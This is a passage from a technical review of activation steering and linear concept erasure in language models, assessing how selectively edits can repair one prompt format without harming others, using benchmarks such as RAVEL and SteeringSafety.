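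Even a loss of 0.6 points on the other formats can outweigh the gain on A if A is rare. Suppose the detector catches 95% of A's prompts and the edit raises accuracy on those by 40 points, so that average accuracy on A rises by 38 points. If only 1% of all prompts use format A, the gain across all prompts is 0.38 points and the loss is 0.59. The edit raises accuracy across all prompts only if A accounts for more than about 1.6% of them.

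The simplest detector looks at the text. The software that adds a chat template already knows it has done so, although a search for "Q:" could also match something the user quoted. Where the text isn't enough, the detector can use activations. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a method of this kind, conditional activation steering, which makes a model refuse harmful requests:

1. Learn a direction from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts.
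2. At one layer, score how well a new prompt's activation matches that direction.
3. If the score is on the chosen side of a threshold, add a refusal vector at later layers.

The layer, threshold and side are those with the highest F1 score on validation prompts. F1 balances missed detections against false ones, but it doesn't measure how much harm a wrong edit does. For a format repair, it would be better to choose the threshold that maximises expected accuracy on the mix of prompts the model will receive.

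Early separation helps a gate even if the features overlap again later. If Sandoval's counts are right, layer 7 would be a good place to detect the format and layer 10 a possible place to edit. The high overlap at layer 10 wouldn't affect the detector, because it would already have run at layer 7. Detection might work without the early dip in overlap, since Devbunova's probes could identify the benchmark format at every layer tested.

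If two formats produce different answers, their vectors must differ somewhere at every layer, because the later layers compute the answer from those vectors. Re-entanglement can make the difference harder to find, but can't eliminate it while one format is right and the other wrong.

A researcher could also make the gate permanent by adding an MLP neuron that activates only when the format signal passes a threshold and then writes the correction into the residual stream. This changes the model's weights but doesn't affect B unless the neuron activates by mistake.

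### Linear concept erasure

Another approach is to remove information about the format from the activations, so that later layers have less of it to use. The standard method is least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). Applied to two formats, it guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the format from the edited activations better than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves that this guarantee holds exactly when both formats have the same average activation.

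Many edits would do this. Among those that combine a linear map with a constant shift, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over both formats. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction associated with format, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the formula reduces to the common practice of projecting out a concept's direction when the activations have zero mean and vary equally in every direction.

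LEACE isn't designed to repair one format while preserving the other. Suppose A and B differ only in the feature, which is 15 in A and 10 in B, and half the prompts use each format. LEACE then sets the feature to 12.5 in both. This makes the formats more alike, but it could break B as easily as it fixes A.

Erasing the format also removes content that is correlated with it. Suppose 80% of the prompts in format A are about decimals, compared with 20% in format B. A decimal question shifts activations by 5 along one axis, and format A shifts them by 4 along a perpendicular axis. The averages for the two formats then differ by (0.6 × 5, 4) = (3, 4). Making the averages equal requires removing this whole difference, including the 3 units that come from decimals. An orthogonal projection that removes this direction would change the decimal shift from (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4), a 36% loss along the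 decimal axis.

Writing every question in both formats removes this correlation, but the format can still be correlated with the answer the model is about to give. If format A usually leads to the wrong answer and format B to the right one, part of the average difference comes from the answers. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters propose SPLICE, an eraser that preserves the activations' covariance with a chosen label, in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025). They expect this to help most when the later layers stay fixed, as is usual in a language model.

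SPLICE requires the format and the protected label to correspond to different directions. A single question that the model always gets wrong in A and right in B, such as Sandoval's, can't meet this requirement, because the format and the model's answer vary together perfectly. Researchers would need other questions that the model sometimes gets right in A or wrong in B.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, by He, Li and colleagues (2026), proves a related limit. If a task and the attribute to be erased are correlated, LEACE must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly detectable among examples with the same task label. He, Li and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Erasing the tube with LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUC for the diagnosis from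 0.907 to 0.731. Attackers who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

A variant that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis kept the diagnostic AUC at 0.865 and hid the tube about equally well. The equivalent for prompt formats would be to equalise the averages of A and B separately for each kind of question or answer.

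The choice of eraser also affects how much erasure harms a language model's predictions. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, which raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Another eraser with the same guarantee, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A large drop in performance after erasure therefore doesn't show how much the model relied on the concept unless we know what other damage the eraser did.

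LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but a transformer's later layers are nonlinear. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) warns that reduced linear access is "not absence of semantic information". Nonlinear methods can remove more, but they can also lose more of the representation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions.

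Later layers can also rebuild what an eraser removes. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that LEACE removed a property, but within one attention step it was nearly as easy to decode as before. LEACE's guarantee covered only the average over tokens, so individual tokens could still carry the information. Something similar could easily happen with prompt formats, since the template markers stay in the prompt and later attention heads can read them again.

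### Two uses of one feature, and new formats

Detecting the format doesn't help when a feature has two uses within the same format. Suppose one Q&A prompt asks whether 9.8 or 9.11 is the larger decimal, and another asks which is the newer software version. The feature has a strength of 15 in both, and the model answers "9.11" to both. Lowering the feature could correct the first answer and break the second. Premises 4 and 5 are then true of the two uses, and the argument from overlap comes closest to succeeding.

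A gate would have to distinguish decimals from versions. Because the model gives the same answer to both, its vectors at the final token might also be the same. In the autoencoders with opposite features, for example, strengths of 0.3 and 0 produce exactly the same internal state as strengths of 0.6 and 0.3, so no later rule can distinguish the two cases. In a transformer, the word "version" is still available at an earlier token, but an edit that reads only the last token might not be able to use it.

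This problem may be common, since a format is often bad for some questions and good for others. An edit applied to every prompt in format A could fix the answers to the first group of questions and worsen the answers to the second.

An edit chosen for A and B may also fail on new formats. A cap at 10 might suit A and B but damage a third format in which a strength of 14 is correct. A detector trained on A and B will classify the third format as one or the other, and the 2% false-detection rate no longer applies. An exact text match is safer because it leaves unfamiliar formats alone, but it can't repair them. Erasure has the same limitation, because LEACE equalises only the averages of the formats used to fit it. To find out how an edit affects unfamiliar formats, researchers need to leave some formats out when choosing the edit, then test it on those.

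## Measured side effects of targeted interventions

Researchers can check whether a repair to one format harms another by testing the model on both formats before and after the edit, but hardly anyone has done this. In most experiments on side effects, researchers edit a fact, a topic, a task or a type of error, then measure what else changes. These experiments give some idea of how selective an edit can be, though the results may not carry over to formats.

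### What a fair test measures

A fair test of whether an edit repairs format A without harming format B has to measure accuracy in both formats, on the target questions and on unrelated tasks, and check that the model still writes coherent text. The edit, including any gate that detects the format, has to run on prompts in both formats.

The test should also count changed answers, because an edit, like a change of template, can switch many of them without moving the average.

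Comparing two edits also requires choosing strengths that produce the same gain in the target format, because two edits at the same numerical strength can have very different effects. Suppose that at strength 1, the first edit raises the score in format A by 10 points and lowers it in format B by 1, while the second raises A by 25 and lowers B by 4. If the first edit needs strength 3 to raise A by 25 points, and lowers B by 8 at that strength, then the second is the better repair because it does less damage to B for the same gain in A.

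Finally, B needs room to get worse. An edit can't visibly harm a task that the model already fails.

### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark that measures both the intended change and the side effects when someone edits a fact. Each fact is an attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent or language. One test goes like this:

1. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and, separately, on a sentence about Tokyo.
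2. At the last token of the city's name, replace part of the Paris activation with the same part of the Tokyo activation.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" and check that the answer is still "French".

The cause score is the share of prompts where the target attribute changes as intended. The isolation score is the share where another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over the other attributes. The benchmark combines them:

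disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

This average can mislead because an edit that does nothing can have a combined score of 50%. Its cause score is 0, but its isolation score is 1 if the model answered every prompt correctly before the edit. The table gives the best combined scores for Llama-2-7B, in percent.

| What the edit replaces | New entities | New prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
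| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions found by a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Directions trained for cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions trained for cause and isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

By this measure, swapping SAE features was no better than not intervening. The best method learned its directions from the swaps, and its training also rewarded leaving other attributes unchanged.

When directions were trained only to change a city's continent, editing along them also changed its timezone 62% of the time. When they were also trained to leave other attributes unchanged, most of this side effect disappeared in the same model. The two attributes had seemed entangled because the first method did not train for directions that separate them. A failed selective edit, such as Sandoval's with eight neurons, is therefore weak evidence that no selective edit exists.

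None of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. For country and language, the side effect may be a reasonable inference, since people in a Japanese city would probably speak Japanese. Replacing a larger part of the activation usually raised the cause score but lowered isolation.

Depth mattered too. For the country attribute, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the combined score peaked.

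RAVEL's conditions are attributes, not formats. Some of its prompts are in JSON, and the last column of the table shows that the edits worked on templates the researchers hadn't used to find them. But the researchers split the templates at random, so JSON prompts could appear in both training and testing. The result suggests that one edit can work across several wordings, but it doesn't show that an edit can change how the model responds to one wording without affecting another.

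Researchers still use RAVEL, mostly to compare SAEs. In the *SAEBench* (2025) version, a trained mask selects which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The most recent example is *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026). One set of its SAEs, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged 0.70 on cause and 0.74 on isolation. These SAEs did much better than Huang and colleagues' SAEs on Llama-2-7B, but the edits still disturbed other attributes in about a quarter of tests.

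Results for other models are less consistent. *MIB* (2025) found that the country, continent and language of a city were generally separable, but less so in Llama-3. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applied the benchmark to Llama-3.1-8B. It used five times as many training pairs about the target attribute as about the other attributes, which could favour cause over isolation.

Comparing scores also requires checking how each paper defines them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for example, uses "isolation" for the combined score. It also warns that the default RAVEL data in the SAE benchmark are suitable only for Gemma-2-2B.

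### Swapping names between nearly orthogonal features

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around an SAE with nearly orthogonal features and tested whether this made edits more selective. In 30 maths problems about men and boys, they swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another, using 12 names. They used four strengths of the penalty on cosine similarity between features, including zero, with 3,960 examples for each.

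The new name appeared in 62.2% of solutions without a penalty and in 74.9% with the strictest penalty. Maths accuracy stayed between 60% and 66% at every penalty and swap strength. This is a weak test of isolation because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the answers to these problems don't depend on anyone's name. Accuracy was just as stable without a penalty, so orthogonality can't explain the stability.

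Two other measures are more informative. "Text kept" is the share of the original solution's tokens that appear in the same order after the swap. "Feature shift" is a divergence between the features active in the two solutions, and is 0 when the features are active in the same proportions in both.

| Penalty | Names: text kept | Names: feature shift | Animals: text kept | Animals: feature shift |
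|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 | 0.761 | 0.259 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 | 0.793 | 0.243 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.797 | 0.229 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 | 0.819 | 0.246 |

Each increase in the penalty made the features more orthogonal but didn't always reduce the side effects. For names, the two moderate penalties made both side-effect measures worse, and the strictest improved them only slightly. For animals, the text measure improved with each increase, while the feature shift was smallest at a moderate penalty.

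The method also takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning the SAE and then the model took about 24 hours on four GPUs, and the strictest penalty left about a third fewer features in use. The method might help someone building a model that is easier to edit, but using it on an existing model requires retraining it. The experiment covered concepts in the text, not prompt formats.

### Arithmetic and poetry in GPT-2

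Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, tested whether strengthening one task harms another. They multiplied the outputs of neurons in GPT-2 Medium that were more active on a task's examples than on neutral text. Arithmetic responded best to changes at layer 8, and poetry at layer 21.

Amplifying 15 arithmetic neurons at layer 8 lowered poetry fluency by 8 to 12 percentage points. The poetry edit at layer 21 did not meaningfully change arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to layer order, since changes at layer 8 carry forward to layer 21, but the arithmetic at layer 8 is finished before layer 21 runs.

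This is plausible and would be useful for choosing where to edit. A change at layer 8 passes through 15 more layers, compared with two for a change at layer 21. But an arithmetic answer also passes through layer 21, so a late position alone doesn't make an edit safe.

The experiment does not settle whether one format can be changed alone. On the arithmetic tasks, GPT-2 gave the correct token a probability of only 0.003 to 0.026, so the poetry edit could hardly lower it further. The two edits may also have differed in strength. The arithmetic edit multiplied outputs by 2.5, just above the range in the main experiments, and the paper gives no figure for the poetry edit. "Fluency" isn't among the paper's four evaluation metrics.

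The 8-to-12-point loss also contradicts Akhtar and colleagues' statement, just before they report it, that the same layer-8 intervention has almost no effect on poetry or coding. Without a comparison with random neurons at layer 8, we can't tell whether the loss, if it is real, comes from anything specific to arithmetic.

### Obvious and elusive hallucinations

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, tried to separate obvious errors from elusive ones in models that process images and text. They asked 40 volunteers to find the wrong word in short image descriptions within 15 seconds. An error counted as obvious if at least four of five people found it, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but took a long time.

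For each kind, they subtracted the model's average activation on correct descriptions from its average on wrong ones. They then removed most of the resulting direction from the residual stream and asked the model whether each description matched its image. The table shows changes in percentage points. The first two columns of results show the change in the probability of a wrong answer, so a negative number is an improvement.

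| Model | Edit aimed at | Obvious errors | Elusive errors | Accuracy on correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Obvious | −32.1 | −25.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Elusive | −19.6 | −16.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Obvious | −8.1 | −4.8 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Elusive | −17.4 | −15.1 | −1.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Obvious | −35.3 | −26.6 | +1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Elusive | −17.5 | −19.4 | −3.3 |

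At these settings, the edits weren't selective. Each one had at least 59% as much effect on the other kind of error as on its target, and in both Qwen models the edit aimed at elusive errors had more effect on obvious ones. Within each model, one of the two edits had a stronger effect than the other on both kinds of error.

Pang and colleagues get a better result when they compare the two edits at similar reductions in obvious errors. The edit aimed at elusive errors then reduces elusive errors more than the other edit does. The directions therefore differ in what they affect, but neither affects only its target.

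The spill-over is welcome here because reducing the other kind of hallucination is also desirable. Scores on two general benchmarks changed little, by between −2.2 and +0.4 points. But much of the improvement in the 3B model came from greater caution. The edit aimed at obvious errors raised the probability of "Uncertain" on those errors by 26.3 points, but raised accuracy by only 5.8.

The two directions had a low cosine similarity in early layers and a higher one in deeper layers. Pang and colleagues suggest that the early differences make selective intervention possible in lower layers. In the main experiment, however, they chose directions from layers 20 to 29, in models with 28 or 36 layers, and removed each direction at every layer. When they compared directions from different depths, those from the middle and late layers usually reduced errors most. An early edit might be more selective,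 but it might also be too weak to be useful.

### Editing only when a condition is met

All the edits so far apply to every prompt. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) instead used the gated method described earlier to make models refuse only harmful requests. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the gate depends on the activation at layer 7.

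The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused before and after the edit. The test used 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones that the researchers had held back.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

Without the gate, the refusal vector also made models refuse harmless requests. With the gate, refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 2.2 percentage points, or 11 prompts out of 500. The vector is the same in both cases, so the selectivity comes entirely from the gate.

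The gate was meant to respond to the topic of the request. However, the harmful and harmless test prompts came from two different datasets, so the gate may partly have detected their style, as Devbunova's standard probe detected the benchmark layout. Detecting style would be a flaw in a safety filter, but it would be the gate's purpose in a format repair.

In a second, better-controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues paraphrased 1,300 ordinary prompts into five sensitive categories, such as legal opinions and hate speech, and could still add or remove refusals in chosen categories.

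Refusal rates don't measure whether steering made the remaining answers worse. In one of the paper's examples, the conditionally steered model no longer refuses to name two countries that use the euro, but the first "country" it names is the European Union. A test that counts only refusals would record this answer as a success. The model is small (1.8 billion parameters) and may have made the same mistake without steering.

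According to the survey of earlier work in *GAPS*, a 2025 method called DSAS replaces the on-off gate with a trained probe that scales the edit up or down. This could avoid a sudden change at the threshold, but it would apply a weak edit to many prompts that don't need one.

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses a condition vector to detect whether an argument is logically valid, then steers in one direction for valid arguments and in the opposite direction for invalid ones. Accuracy on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose by up to 15 percentage points. This provides little evidence about side effects, because detecting validity is already the task, and one could take the answer directly from the detection step.

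### Broad evaluations of steering

A researcher who checks only one or two behaviours besides the targeted one may miss the one that changed. Several recent evaluations check many behaviours at once, but none compares prompt formats.

*SteeringSafety* (2025) steered three models towards three safety-related goals with five methods, and measured the change on other safety datasets. It defines entanglement as the size of these changes:

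entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

This score measures causal entanglement because it comes from an intervention. But it squares each change, so improvements count as side effects, and random variation between runs also raises it. *SteeringSafety* therefore separates harmful changes from beneficial ones. The changes were skewed towards harm, not just random. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful ones made up 84.3% of the squared total, so they were typically almost twice as large as the beneficial ones.

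*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) accounts for steering strength more fully. It first finds how strongly a model can be steered towards each behaviour before the text degrades, and drops directions that don't reliably change the behaviour they target. For each remaining direction, it estimates how much each of 67 behaviours changes per unit of steering, which gives a matrix with a row for each direction and a column for each behaviour.

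The same layout would work for formats, with a row for the repair and a column for accuracy in each format. The slopes would give the accuracy lost in format B for each point gained in format A, at least over the range where both change roughly in proportion to the strength of the repair.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) compares steering methods to fine-tuning and prompting, and measures side effects on language quality, task performance, safety and reliability. On both models tested, any steering method that had a larger effect on its target than prompting did also had larger side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effects and the side effects.

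The ranking depends partly on how the evaluation combines different side effects into one score. Lee and colleagues also found that conditional steering usually beat prompting at confining a model to one topic, although they measured only refusals. Still, prompting is a strong alternative for repairing a format. If format B works, software can often rewrite the question from A into B without changing the model. Any edit to the model should outperform this rewriting, which has no side effects on questions already in B.

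### How often edits were selective, and whether overlap predicted it

Edits without a gate were rarely very selective. The edits to hallucinations had large side effects, and the best RAVEL method's combined score was well below perfect. Miller and colleagues preserved maths accuracy, but on problems that their edit had no reason to affect. Lee and colleagues' gated edit had the best ratio of intended to unintended change, with gains of 33 to 64 points on harmful requests and losses of about 1 to 2 points on harmless ones.

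No one has tested whether gates would work as well on formats as on harmful requests, but formats are usually easier to recognise. Questions that need opposite corrections within the same format would still be a problem.

None of these experiments counted the features that two conditions share and then tested whether the count predicted the damage from an edit. The nearest evidence uses other measures of similarity, and it is mixed:

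- In Lee and colleagues' second experiment, confining a model to one category worked better when that category's prompts were further in meaning from the others. Hate speech was easier to separate than legal opinions. The distances came from a separate text-embedding model, so they describe the prompts and not the steered model's features.
- Pang and colleagues' directions were most similar in deep layers, and the edits based on deep-layer directions spilled over. This fits the idea that similar directions cause side effects. But without a matching test of early directions, it can't show that less similar ones would have been more selective.
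- *C2R* (2026) trained SAEs with fewer split and absorbed features, which should make each feature a cleaner target. Their RAVEL score was only comparable to that of ordinary SAEs.
- Miller and colleagues lowered the cosines between features step by step, and side effects on the name problems got worse before they got better.

Similarity between conditions seems somewhat useful for predicting how hard they are to tell apart, which matters for a gate. There is much less evidence that it predicts what happens after an ungated edit.

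Two experiments intervened in two formats. Opiełka and colleagues used function vectors to test whether an antonym task transfers from multiple choice to word lists, and Feldhus and colleagues ablated the Latent Evaluator and measured the damage to performance on factual questions. Neither experiment repaired an error in one format and then checked the answers in the other.
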